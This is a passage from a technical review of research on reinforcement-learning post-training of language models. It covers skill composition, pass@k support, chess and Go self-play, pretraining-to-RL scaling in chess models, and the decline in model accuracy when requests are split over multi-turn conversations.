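Gemma is the exception, since it learned to combine F and G without seeing a worked combination. Qu later found in the training logs that, before reward training, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts. Those few successes were apparently enough for GRPO to work. Qu concludes that a test on new problems can miss solutions that the model will find during training.

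Sample size alone could explain why the test missed these successes. If each of the six prompts had one success, Gemma's success rate was 6 in 128,000. At that rate, a model would average 0.45 successes in the test's 9,600 attempts, with about a 64% chance of having none. The explanation would be more convincing with the same count for the two Qwen models, which might also have had a few successes and failed to build on them.

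### A conflict over where composition comes from

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) conclude that reward training can extend a model's ability to combine skills but cannot teach that ability from scratch. They acknowledge that this conclusion is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues.

The task is arithmetic with eleven symbols, which stand for the numbers 0 to 10 in an order that changes with every problem. Results wrap around at 11, so 7 + 8 gives 4. In some problems the model applies a list of steps to a known number, and in others it works back to an unknown one. A composition problem chains several of these problems, so that the answer to the first part appears in the second.

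One copy of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights trained on worked solutions that included two-part compositions, while another trained only on single problems. Both then trained with rewards on compositions of three to five parts. The first copy improved substantially, but the second did not improve at all, although it had learned to solve the individual parts.

The two studies differ in at least six ways:

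| | Yuan and colleagues | Krishnamurthy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the model | 8 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Combinations practised with rewards | two functions | three to five parts |
| Practice problems | 50,000 | 1,024 |
| Attempts per group | 16 | 8 |
| Sampling temperature | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Penalty for leaving the starting model | none | 0.05 |

The length of the practice problems is probably the most important difference. Suppose a model correctly carries a result from one operation to the next once in 100 tries. It would solve a two-operation problem about once in 100 attempts, but a three-operation problem only about once in 10,000. One pass through 50,000 two-operation problems, with 16 attempts each, would produce about 8,000 successes. One pass through 1,024 three-operation problems, with 8 attempts each, would produce about one. Krishnamurthy and colleagues went through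 their problems more than once, but some had four or five operations and would have been much harder.

Familiarity with the format may matter too. A Llama model's training data includes many nested function calls in ordinary code, but chains of puzzles in relabelled arithmetic are unusual. The low temperature and the penalty would also have made unusual attempts rarer.

If this reading is right, the studies agree about the mechanism. Qu's results also fit, because rewards taught combinations only where the model could already produce a complete one by chance. The reading remains a guess, because Krishnamurthy and colleagues do not report pass@k for their second copy before reward training. Training that copy with rewards on two-part problems would test it directly.

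Researchers also disagree about whether models can learn to combine skills by practising each one separately. *OMEGA* (2025) used rewards to train models on pairs of mathematical skills, with each skill practised separately. The models often scored above 69% on each skill but in almost all cases failed on problems that needed both. Yuan and colleagues reply that this training gave the models no reason to learn to combine skills. However, *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) also trained a Qwen model only on single skills, in this case writing six kinds of program that simulate moving objects, and the model then wrote programs that combined them. The paper's explanation is that code for one effect can be joined to code for another, whereas a mathematics problem may need a new idea to connect the two skills. The Qwen model still scored near zero on qualitatively new kinds of motion.

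In another experiment by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, a model learned through rewards to choose between methods it already had. They taught one copy of the Qwen model to solve single problems by working forwards, a second by working backwards, and a third by either method at random. After reward training on problems with six to nine steps, the copies scored 58%, 51% and 96%, respectively. The third copy had learned to work forwards from known numbers and backwards to unknown ones, while the other two never developed the method they lacked.

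### Chains, branches and expression trees

If practising individual operations were enough for a model to learn to combine them, developers could reward only small tasks that are easy to check. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with data structures, the arrangements programs use to store information. A single operation might insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, to give [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined task continues by deleting the item at position 0 and inserting 5 at position 1, giving [2, 5, 4, 3].

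One copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained with rewards for single operations and another with rewards for combined tasks, for the same number of steps. The first got better at single operations but gained little on combined tasks. The second got better at combined tasks and generally did about as well as the first on single operations. Models from the Olmo and Llama families showed the same asymmetry on chains that mixed insertions with deletions.

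Difficulty depended heavily on how the operations were combined. Repeating one operation was the easiest. When the model had to alternate between insertion and deletion, practice on single operations helped little or not at all. The hardest task was building a segment tree, which requires the model to work out several branches and later merge them, retrieving results from much earlier in its own text. The copy trained on single operations performed the individual operations almost perfectly, but its score soon fell to near zero as these problems grew.

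He and colleagues give two reasons for the asymmetry. Errors accumulate, so a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 30 steps without a mistake only 21% of the time. The model also has to work on lists and trees produced by its own earlier steps, which may be unlike any it saw when practicing single operations.

*Composition-RL* (2026) applies the same idea to existing training problems by joining them in pairs, so that the answer to the first becomes part of the second. Practice on these pairs helped models solve chains of three problems. A model with 4 billion weights solved 69% of the chains after practicing on pairs, compared with 40% after practicing on the original problems. A model with 30 billion weights solved 78%, compared with 58%.

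A longer chain doesn't necessarily need a new kind of combination, so a rising score on longer problems may only show that the model can carry out more steps of the same kind. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, separate the length of a solution from its structure by drawing each Countdown solution as a tree. The expression (3 + 5) × (9 − 6) is balanced, because each side of the multiplication has one operation. The expression 30 − (2 × (7 − 4)) is unbalanced, because the first minus sign has a single number on its left and two operations on its right.

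Models trained only with RL solved problems with more numbers than they had trained on, and used tree shapes absent from training. They learned shallow, balanced trees first, and remained less reliable on right-heavy trees than on other trees of the same depth, possibly because a right-heavy expression starts with a number whose usefulness depends on everything after it. A model that writes from left to right has to choose that number before writing the rest.

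### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied skills closer to everyday use, namely recalling facts and reading new ones. They wrote biographies of fictional people. If a model is asked what job the business partner of a newspaper's chief editor has, it might have to find the editor in its prompt and recall the partner from its training.

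They fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on the two skills separately, and another on questions that needed both skills. The table shows each copy's accuracy on questions that needed both, before any reward training. A chain is a sequence of relations, such as "business partner, then occupation".

| Fine-tuning | Chains from training | New chains of familiar relations | Chains with a relation absent from training questions |
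|---|---|---|---|
| Separate skills | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| Combined questions | 90% | 76% | 18% |

The second copy had learned the chains very well, but it did worse than the first when a relation was new. Cheng and colleagues then gave the first copy rewards on 12,800 combined questions, and its accuracy nearly doubled on all three kinds of test. It also remained more accurate than it had been before reward training when both versions were allowed up to 512 attempts per question. By contrast, the version trained on combined questions matched its reward-trained successor within 32 attempts. Before reward training, 86% of the first copy's errors came from misreading facts in the prompt, while afterwards 70% of its remaining errors came from failing to recall facts from training.

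This model already answered between a quarter and a third of combined questions correctly before reward training, so the training had many correct answers to reinforce from the start. It therefore did not face the difficulty that stopped Qu's model.

Models that had learned only one of the skills gained less from rewards than the model with both, but more than the models trained on combined questions. Cheng and colleagues therefore slightly overstate their case when they call mastery of both skills a strict prerequisite.

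### Support and primitive coverage

Qu proposes two measurements to predict what reward training will do. *Full-solution support* is the extent to which a model already produces complete correct solutions within a feasible number of attempts, and pass@k estimates it. *Primitive coverage* is the model's success rate on the weakest operation that a problem needs:

c(x) = min(q₁, …, q_m)

Here q_j is the probability that the model performs the j-th operation correctly when the prompt names it and supplies the right intermediate result. If the model performs three operations at rates of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.40, its coverage is 0.40. The measurements lead to three predictions:

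- **Both high.** Rewards make existing solutions more reliable, so pass@1 rises much more than pass@k at large k.
- **High coverage, low support.** The model has the parts but seldom assembles them. Rewards can work if a complete solution turns up during training. Otherwise the model needs worked combinations, easier problems first, or rewards for intermediate steps.
- **Both low.** The model lacks at least one operation and should learn it before reward training, through midtraining or demonstrations.

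High support with low coverage would suggest that the experimenter has broken the task down wrongly or that the model is using a shortcut.

Support predicts Qu's results well. Within each of the three models, the six training histories rank in the same order by pass@64 before rewards as by pass@1 afterwards, apart from the Gemma exception. Initial pass@1 is a less reliable predictor. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the version trained on F and 300 combinations started with a lower pass@1 than the version trained on F, G and 100 combinations (0.5% against 4.6%), but ended with the better score. Its initial pass@64 was higher (9.3% against 7.3%).

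The results from those same two versions fit poorly with primitive coverage as a predictor. The version that finished ahead had been trained on G only inside combinations. It could use G there but performed it alone only 1% of the time, so its coverage was close to zero, while the other version had full coverage. Qu accepts that the experiments do not establish that primitive coverage adds predictive power beyond full-solution support. Teaching G did help when the number of worked combinations was held at 100, but it also raised support, so the effects of coverage and support are hard to separate.

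Cheng and colleagues provide better evidence for the importance of primitive coverage, which is a model's command of the individual operations. They fine-tuned one model on a tenth of the combined questions and another on a fifth, which gave both about the same starting accuracy as the model with both separate skills. The same rewards then helped these two models very little. However, models with equal accuracy can differ in how many problems they solve at least once in k attempts (pass@k). To isolate the effect of primitive coverage, an experiment would need models that match on pass@k and differ only in their command of the individual operations.

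A model may also need more than knowledge of the individual operations to combine them. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, exposure to the operations alone was not enough for combinations to emerge. That also depended on whether pretraining had organised the operations into procedures.

### The coverage principle

Qu's idea of support comes partly from theoretical work. As Qu summarises it, *The Coverage Principle* (2025) defines a pretrained model's *coverage* by the probability it gives to good responses, and shows that coverage, more than pretraining loss alone, affects how well later training and search can recover such responses. (Coverage in this sense corresponds to Qu's full-solution support, not to primitive coverage.)

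Two models can have the same average loss but different coverage. Suppose that two problems each have one correct solution. Model A gives both solutions a probability of 0.01, while model B gives one 0.1 and the other 0.001. Their average loss on the solutions is the same, because 0.01 × 0.01 equals 0.1 × 0.001. With 256 attempts per problem, A has a 92% chance of solving each. B is almost certain to solve the first but has only a 23% chance of solving the second. Training with rewards would therefore be more likely to produce correct solutions to reinforce on both problems if it started from A.

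Qu also cites *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), which found that a high score after supervised fine-tuning can precede a worse final model, and that pass@k at large k predicts the outcome of reward training much better than that score does. The reversal in Qu's Qwen2.5 results is a small example of this pattern. The Gemma exception shows a practical limit, since the coverage that matters may be too low to measure with a feasible number of attempts.

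### The free-energy account

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, approach the question through a formula from physics. Free energy balances a system's energy against its disorder. In their analogy, a response with a high reward has low energy, and a penalty keeps the trained model's probabilities q close to the starting model's probabilities p₀. Training maximises

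E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(q ‖ p₀)

where R is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution is

q(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that depends on its reward, so a response that starts at exactly zero stays there.

If a correct answer has a reward of 1, a wrong one has 0, and β is 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. A correct answer with a starting probability of one in a million would rise to about 2%. With β at 0.05, it would rise to 99.8%. Reweighting alone could therefore produce a large jump in a benchmark score.

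The formula assumes that training can take every response into account, but RL learns only from the responses it samples. In this example, a model would need a million attempts on average to find the answer once. Sampling explains the failure of Qu's Qwen models better than the penalty does, because no choice of β can help if every reward is zero.

A language model gives almost every string at least a tiny probability, so almost any behaviour is strictly possible. Li and Liu therefore use *accessible support*, the set of behaviours a model can produce within a realistic budget for sampling and training. They call a change within this set "elicitation" and a change to the set itself "creation". Li and Liu present no experiments, but Qu's models provide plausible examples of the four cases that follow.

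| Case | Behaviour before reward training | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Covered by demonstrations | common | Qwen3-1.7B after F, G and 300 combinations |
| In the tail | rare, but found by repeated sampling | Gemma after F and G |
| Behind a barrier | requires a run of unlikely steps | Qwen3-1.7B after F and G |
| Unsupported | out of reach | Qwen3-1.7B after F alone |

In the last two examples, both models scored zero on combined problems before and after rewards, but a test of G alone distinguishes them. Before reward training, the model trained on both operations performed G perfectly, and the one trained on F alone never did. Such a test is harder to design for ordinary mathematics problems, which can often be split into steps in more than one way. The result also depends on the number of attempts, since experimenters who stop at 64 will report the creation of a skill more often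 than those who continue to 10,000.

Li and Liu are right that the name of the training method does not show whether training elicited a capability or created it. Supervised fine-tuning also fits their formula if the reward is β times the logarithm of p_demo/p₀, where p_demo is the probability of a response among the demonstrations. Almost any change in a model's behaviour can be written as a reweighting in this way, so the formula alone cannot distinguish elicitation from creation. That distinction depends on accessible support, which still has to be measured by sampling the earlier model many times.

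They credit creation to search, tools, new information and feedback on intermediate steps, with rewards as one part of the system. The deeper nesting that Yuan and colleagues found is a difficult case for this view. Their model had no tools, worked examples of nesting or feedback on its steps, yet it learned to solve five-function problems that the earlier model rarely solved in 1,024 attempts. Practice on easier combinations seems to have been enough for the model to learn to solve harder ones.

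### Midtraining and the edge of competence

If rewards help only when a model can already reach a solution, developers can use midtraining to put one within reach. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) varied pretraining, midtraining and RL together in controlled reasoning tasks. According to Qu, they found that the benefit of rewards depended strongly on whether problems were near the limit of what the model could already do. Moving part of a fixed computing budget from RL to midtraining could also substantially improve how well the model generalised.

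Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe the same work as showing that models extend their reasoning to harder problems when they practise on problems slightly more difficult than those in pretraining. Their own experiments partly support this. The copy that could only work backwards improved from 25% to 51% on six- to nine-step problems when it practised on problems of that length, but fell to 18% when it practised on the shorter ones it had already learned.

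Cheng and colleagues question how such studies define a new skill. A longer chain of additions, subtractions and multiplications extends a pattern the model has already practised, whereas their own hardest questions require it to use a relation that no training question contained.

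## Chess learned from games, from reasoning examples and from self-play

Chess has exact rules, a clear result and billions of recorded games. A program can learn it by predicting the moves in those records, by studying examples of analysis or by playing against itself, and researchers can compare these methods on one scale of playing strength. They can't make the same comparison with language models, because reward training normally starts from a model that has already learned from human text.

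### Human games and self-play in Go

The best-known experiments began with Go. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) introduced AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind with two kinds of neural network. A policy network proposes moves, and a value network predicts the winner. According to DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, quoted in a RealKM article of the same title, the networks learned from 30 million moves by human experts until they could predict the human move 57% of the time. The previous record was 44%. AlphaGo then improved by playing against itself. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016.

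Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. DeepMind (2017) wanted to do without them because human knowledge can be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver and colleagues, 2017) reports that the new program started from the rules alone and beat an earlier version of AlphaGo, which had defeated a champion, by 100 games to 0. A program can therefore reach superhuman play at Go without learning from human games. The score does not measure how much human games had helped or hindered AlphaGo, because the two programs also used different networks.

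### The self-play loop

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, made the method more general and applied it to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Their program, AlphaZero, starts with random weights and repeats these steps:

1. The network reads a position and produces a probability p for each move and a value v, its forecast of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
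2. A search runs 800 simulations from that position. Each simulation prefers moves that have a high probability, have led to good values and have had few visits so far.
3. The share of simulations that went through each move becomes a new set of probabilities, π. The program draws its move from π.
4. The program does the same for the other side, and so on until the game ends. The rules then give the result z.
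5. Training moves p towards π and v towards z at the positions of the game. The next games use the new weights.

The loss for one position is

l = (z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search, and the third keeps the weights small.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The search finds that the first move loses the queen a few moves later, so it runs 120 simulations on that move, 640 on the second and 40 on the third. The target π is then 0.15, 0.80 and 0.05. The second term of the loss is about 1.15 and would fall to 0.61 if the network matched the target.

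That term has the same form as the loss in supervised fine-tuning. In a sense, AlphaZero learns from demonstrations, but its own network and search produce them, and they get better as the network does. The feedback is also much richer than in the reward training of language models. A chess game has only one result, but the search supplies a target for every position in it. Learning can start from random weights because some games between random players end in checkmate. In contrast, Qu's models that had learned two string operations separately almost never produced a success to reinforce.

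AlphaZero's self-play depends on the rules of chess, which it uses to work out the position after each simulated move, recognise the end of a game and score it. Applying the rules takes so little computation that AlphaZero played 44 million games in nine hours, about 1,360 a second, although this took 5,000 of Google's specialised processors. The program also had a little help beyond the rules, such as a network design suited to a board divided into squares.

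After four hours of training, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program that relied on handcrafted evaluation and a very fast search. In a 100-game match, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none, while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. The two programs ran on different hardware, so the match is not a clean comparison of learning with handcrafting. Although it had no recorded games to copy, AlphaZero also discovered the twelve most popular human openings during training and played each of them frequently.

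Silver and colleagues used the same method for each game but trained a separate network for each one. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning in games, points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

### Models that outplay the people they imitate

A model can also learn chess the way a language model learns text, by predicting the next token of recorded games. For *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), Karvonen trained a standard language model on 16 million games from the website Lichess, with no chess knowledge built in. An earlier project had trained a model on about 133,000 human games of Othello, with poor results, and Karvonen suspected that this was too little data.

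In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that such a model can play better than any of the people it imitates. They trained transformers with 50 million weights on Lichess games between players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models received the written moves and the result, but no board, rules or ratings. To rate each model, the researchers had it play 300 games against Stockfish at three limited strength levels. A model that could not produce a legal move in five tries lost the game.

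At a temperature near zero, where a model almost always plays its most probable move, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 reached ratings of roughly 1450 to 1500. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 1450 should score about 93% against one rated 1000. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

Zhang and colleagues explain the improvement as a majority vote. Prediction training fits the average of the players' choices. If player i makes move y in position x with probability fᵢ(y|x), the ideal model of k players learns

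f(y|x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y|x)

A model that plays by this average cannot beat the best player, because an average never exceeds its highest value. A temperature τ below 1 raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results, which favours the most common move. Suppose that in some position players find the right move 40% of the time and make each of six different mistakes 10% of the time. A model that copies these frequencies is also right 40% of the time, but at τ = 0.5 it is right 73% of the time, and near zero almost always. If the other 60% of moves are all the same mistake, however, a model with a temperature near zero makes that mistake almost every time.

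The method therefore works only if the players make different errors. The model trained on data with the 1500 limit did not improve on its players, perhaps because their moves varied less than those in the data with lower limits. This difference was measured only in common positions, mostly openings and endgames. At the lower temperature, the 1000 model chose Stockfish's top move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. Its estimated chance of winning rose by only about 2 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 in some positions, presumably those where a blunder was likely. Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors this way does not show that a model can find solutions human experts could not.

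### Games, then analysis, then puzzles

Shen, Li and colleagues, in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, put chess models through the usual stages of language-model training.

| Stage | Data | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | up to 52 billion tokens of human games | the next token |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 33,000 puzzles | written analysis, then the best line |
| Reinforcement learning | 62,300 puzzles | 1 if every move is right, otherwise 0 |

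Each move takes four tokens: the piece, its starting square, its destination and a marker for special cases such as check. The researchers pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion weights. They ran the main reward experiments on four sizes between 20 million and 680 million, in 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. They removed every pretraining game that passed through a puzzle's starting position, so that the puzzles would be new to the models.

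The analysis consists entirely of moves. For each puzzle, a pretrained model with 200 million weights proposed eight first moves and played out several continuations from each. A program merged the lines that began alike and wrote them out one after another. A chess engine such as Stockfish then picked the best line as the answer. This resembles one round of AlphaZero's loop, because evaluation turns the model's own proposals into a better training target. But the evaluator here is an outside engine, so some of its chess knowledge enters the training data.

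Fine-tuning on the answers alone gave a higher pass@1 than fine-tuning with the analysis. In the larger models, including the analysis gave a higher pass@16, especially on hard puzzles, so Shen and colleagues included it in the fine-tuning before all of the RL. During RL, the model played its side of each puzzle one move at a time. After a correct move, the environment gave the opponent's reply. Any wrong move ended the attempt with no reward.

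### Pretraining loss and the gain from rewards

For each run, the researchers fitted a line to the success rate R at one attempt per puzzle, as a function of C, the amount of computation spent on RL:

R(C) = R_ref + B · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

R_ref is the success rate after a fixed amount of RL, C_ref, and B is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL. The puzzles were of intermediate difficulty, where the models still had room to improve.

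R_ref depended closely on the pretraining loss L, which measures how well a model predicts moves in human games held back from training. Depending on the choice of C_ref, the rank correlation was between −0.93 and −0.99, and it was strongest after the most RL. With C_ref at 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, the fitted curve is approximately

R_ref = 0.031 + 130 · exp(−12.85 L)

A fall in loss from 0.55 to 0.50 would raise the predicted success rate from about 14% to 24%. Slightly better prediction of ordinary people's moves is therefore associated with much better puzzle solving after training with rewards, even though earning them never requires a human-like move.

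B, the gain from each tenfold increase in RL, was larger in models trained on more tokens (its correlation with the logarithm of the pretraining token count was 0.84) and depended less on model size. Because the fit uses the logarithm, each equal rise in B requires multiplying the token count by the same factor, although the paper's abstract describes the relation as approximately linear in tokens. In fits that left out one model size at a time, ten times as many pretraining tokens raised B by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points.

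To check the law, Shen and colleagues left out each run in turn and predicted it from the others. The typical error was about 2 percentage points, or 1 if they supplied the model's measured pretraining loss. It rose to about 5 points when they left out every run of the largest size, so extrapolating to much bigger models would be risky. The straight line can also hold only approximately and over a limited range, because a success rate cannot exceed 100%. The comparison of sizes may also have been affected by the omission of a planned adjustment for long inputs from the fine-tuning runs. When the researchers tested the adjustment, it helped small models most.

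The law can also be used to divide a computing budget between pretraining and RL for the best pass@1. When the budget is small, most of it should go to pretraining, because RL works poorly when it starts from a weak model. As the budget grows, the best share for RL rises, from about 20% at budgets where the 50-million-weight model is the best choice to about 28% at budgets where the 680-million-weight model is. In the larger models, more pretraining often raised pass@16, while RL hardly changed it and sometimes lowered it, much as in the mathematics experiments of Yue and colleagues.

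### Changes in the choice of moves

Lowering the temperature sharpens all of a model's move probabilities in the same way. If RL did only this, the probabilities after RL would be the earlier ones raised to some power α and rescaled. Shen and colleagues tested this on a model with 50 million weights. After 750 steps of RL, the best-fitting α was 1.35, but sharpening by that amount accounted for only 17% of the difference between the probabilities before and after RL.

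They therefore followed the correct move in each puzzle, using the average of the model's move probabilities over 128 written analyses. Three kinds of change mattered most:

- In *ground-truth amplification*, the correct move was already among the top three and became more likely.
- In *tail discovery*, the correct move started below 5% and outside the top three, then entered the top three.
- In *wrong-mode amplification*, the correct move stayed outside the top three while the model's original favourite, a wrong move, became more likely.

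Amplification of correct moves was the most common change on easy puzzles. The other two changes both became more common on hard ones. In one of the hardest puzzles, the pretrained model assigned about 95% of the probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right move. Fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves. RL then made the right move the most likely, though a wrong move also kept a substantial share of the probability.

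Tail discovery does not necessarily mean that the model acquired a skill. Even before RL, it would play a move with a probability of 4% at least once in 16 attempts about half the time, but it would solve a puzzle that requires three such moves in a row only about once in 15,600 attempts. The study does not report how often the model learned to solve such puzzles through RL, but the flat pass@16 suggests that such gains were rare or that losses on other puzzles offset them.

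After RL, the two models examined, which had 20 million and 50 million weights, also considered more alternatives and better moves in their written analysis. They did not look further ahead, and they still seldom found lines that required deep search.

A model's written analysis can also disagree with the move it then plays. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, trained a language model with 7 billion weights to play chess. Fine-tuning on the best move alone led to the strongest play after RL, but the model's written reasoning was inconsistent with its moves. Fine-tuning on lines of several moves led to comparable play, more stable RL and reasoning that matched the moves.

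### The same pattern in mathematical text

Chess models have a vocabulary of 81 tokens and need no general knowledge, so Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with language. They pretrained an OLMo 2 model with about 1 billion weights on 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from mathematical web text, and took 14 checkpoints between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. They then gave each checkpoint the same fine-tuning on worked solutions and the same RL on 24,900 problems, some from GSM8K and MATH.

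The pattern from chess held for both the score after RL and the gain from each tenfold increase. But all the checkpoints came from one training run of one model, in which loss fell as the token count rose, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of loss and token count. The chess experiments used several model sizes, so they are better evidence on that point. The researchers present the mathematics result as early evidence and do not expect the numbers from chess to apply to language models.

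### The case for learning from experience

In the essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, first author on the AlphaGo papers, and Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner known for his work on reinforcement learning, argue for a change of emphasis in AI. Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) summarises this change as a move beyond learning solely from human data, towards systems that learn autonomously from their own interactions and observations.

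Board games support part of this argument. A model that imitates people can improve on them by avoiding their individual mistakes, but it cannot correct a mistake that most of them share. AlphaZero can, because it tests a move by its consequences rather than by how often people play it. DeepMind's reasons for giving up human games also apply outside Go, since expert demonstrations are expensive in many fields and do not exist for problems that nobody has solved.

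Most tasks lack the perfect simulator and exact score that AlphaZero had. Its search used the simulator hundreds of times for every move. If a simulator is slightly wrong, a search may settle on moves that work only because of the error. The exact score matters as much, because a chess program can't get a winning score without winning the game, whereas a flawed derivation can pass a mathematics checker. Mathematics and programming come closest to having such a score, and language models have gained most clearly from rewards there. Medical advice has no comparable check, and developers can't rerun the same year of a patient's life to compare two treatments.

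Shen and colleagues consider learning from experience alone not yet practical for language models, because a model starting from random weights would almost never earn a reward. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would write a particular five-token answer about once in 10²⁵ attempts. Developers therefore start RL from a pretrained model and need to know how good that model has to be. The need for a pretrained model weakens the case for replacing human data with experience, but not for combining the two. In the chess experiments, the best share of computation for RL grew with the total computation available, although it was still well under half in the largest models tested.

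## Conversation over several turns

Most of the tests described so far give a model everything it needs in one prompt. People who use a chatbot often leave out details at first and add them later, or ask something new after several other questions. A model that answers a complete request well may do worse in either situation.

### One request in several messages

*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) splits requests from existing benchmarks into pieces called *shards*. In one of the original problems, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, the first message asks only how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add his speed, his target and the melting, one fact at a time. The answer is five hours, because Jay gains 12 snowballs an hour, but a model that ignores the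 melting will get three.

Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It had all the shards and chose which one to reveal next, so it could reply to a question with the relevant detail. Nobody told the tested model that the request was incomplete. A program graded every solution the tested model proposed, and the conversation ended after the first correct one or the last shard. The split version therefore allowed several attempts, compared with one for the complete request.

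The researchers tested 15 models on six tasks, with about 100 requests per task and ten runs of each. In a control condition, the model got all the shards at once as a bulleted list, to check that the splitting had not lost any information. These are the scores of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model:

| Task | Original request | All shards in one message | Shards over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
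| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Word problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models and tasks, the bulleted list preserved 95.1% of the original score, while spreading the shards over several turns lowered it by 39% on average. The paper's introduction describes a fall from 90% to 65%, but no model averaged 90% over the six tasks, so the 39% figure is safer to use. Strong and weak models lost about the same share of their scores. Two models that reason at length before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others.

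Newer models have improved a little. According to The Decoder's news report *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward and found a loss of 33%. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%.

Laban and colleagues think their simulation underestimates the problem because their simulated user always supplies every detail eventually and never changes the goal. That is plausible, but real users might also notice and correct a wrong assumption, which the simulated user rarely did.

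### Aptitude and unreliability

A lower average can mean that a model can no longer do some tasks, or that it does the same tasks less dependably. To separate the two, Laban and colleagues used the scores S₁, …, S_N from N = 10 runs of each request:

P = (S₁ + … + S_N) / N

A = 90th percentile of the scores

U = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

P is average performance, A is *aptitude*, or performance in the best runs, and U is *unreliability*, the gap between good and bad runs. They calculate all three for each request and then average over requests. The paper illustrates the difference with an imaginary set of ten requests:

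| Result | P | A | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete requests: nine always solved, one never | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Split requests: six always solved, four never | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Split requests: nine solved in six or seven runs out of ten, one never | 60 | 90 | 90 |

The real results were closer to the last row. On average, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. With split requests, a model's good and bad runs on the same request differed by about 50 points.

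However, this measure of aptitude is lenient. On a task marked right or wrong, a request counts fully towards aptitude even if only two of the ten runs succeed. A model whose success rate on every request fell from 100% to 30% would still have an aptitude of about 85%. Aptitude therefore works much like pass@k with a small k.

Splitting a request over just two turns made GPT-4o much less reliable. The researchers divided each of 31 complex requests into one to eight pieces. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 points with one piece, 49 with two and 71 with eight, while its aptitude fell from 100 to between 87 and 94. Even with the temperature of both the model and the simulated user set to zero, which removes most of the randomness from sampling, GPT-4o's unreliability was about 30 points on split requests, compared with about 3 on complete ones.

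### Early answers and persistent mistakes

Models often proposed a full solution before they had the details. In the coding and mathematics tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the turns and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. This is only a correlation, and the requests on which models wait may differ from the others. Correct programs were also 27% longer when the request was split over several turns than when it was given all at once, which suggests that models kept adding to old attempts instead of starting again.

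Another experiment tested whether the models simply forgot the earlier messages. After the last shard, the user repeated all the shards in one message, said that the earlier solutions were wrong and asked for another attempt. GPT-4o's score on four tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, but it scored 90.9 when the same list was the only message. The last message contained everything, so forgetting cannot explain the remaining 14-point gap, and the earlier turns must have interfered with the answer.

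The researchers added a sentence to GPT-4o's instructions saying that the user might leave out information and that the model could ask for clarification. This raised its score by only about one point.

*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) describes how one misreading can spoil the rest of a conversation. If a user wants a flight "not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records the opposite, every flight it proposes will be wrong. When the user rejects one, the assistant cannot tell from the rejection which recorded constraint is mistaken.

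Their method, Loci, considers every possible target x and gives it a probability b(x), based on the rejection and the recorded constraints. The probability that constraint i is mistaken is then

cᵢ = Σₓ b(x) · [1 − ℓᵢ(x)]

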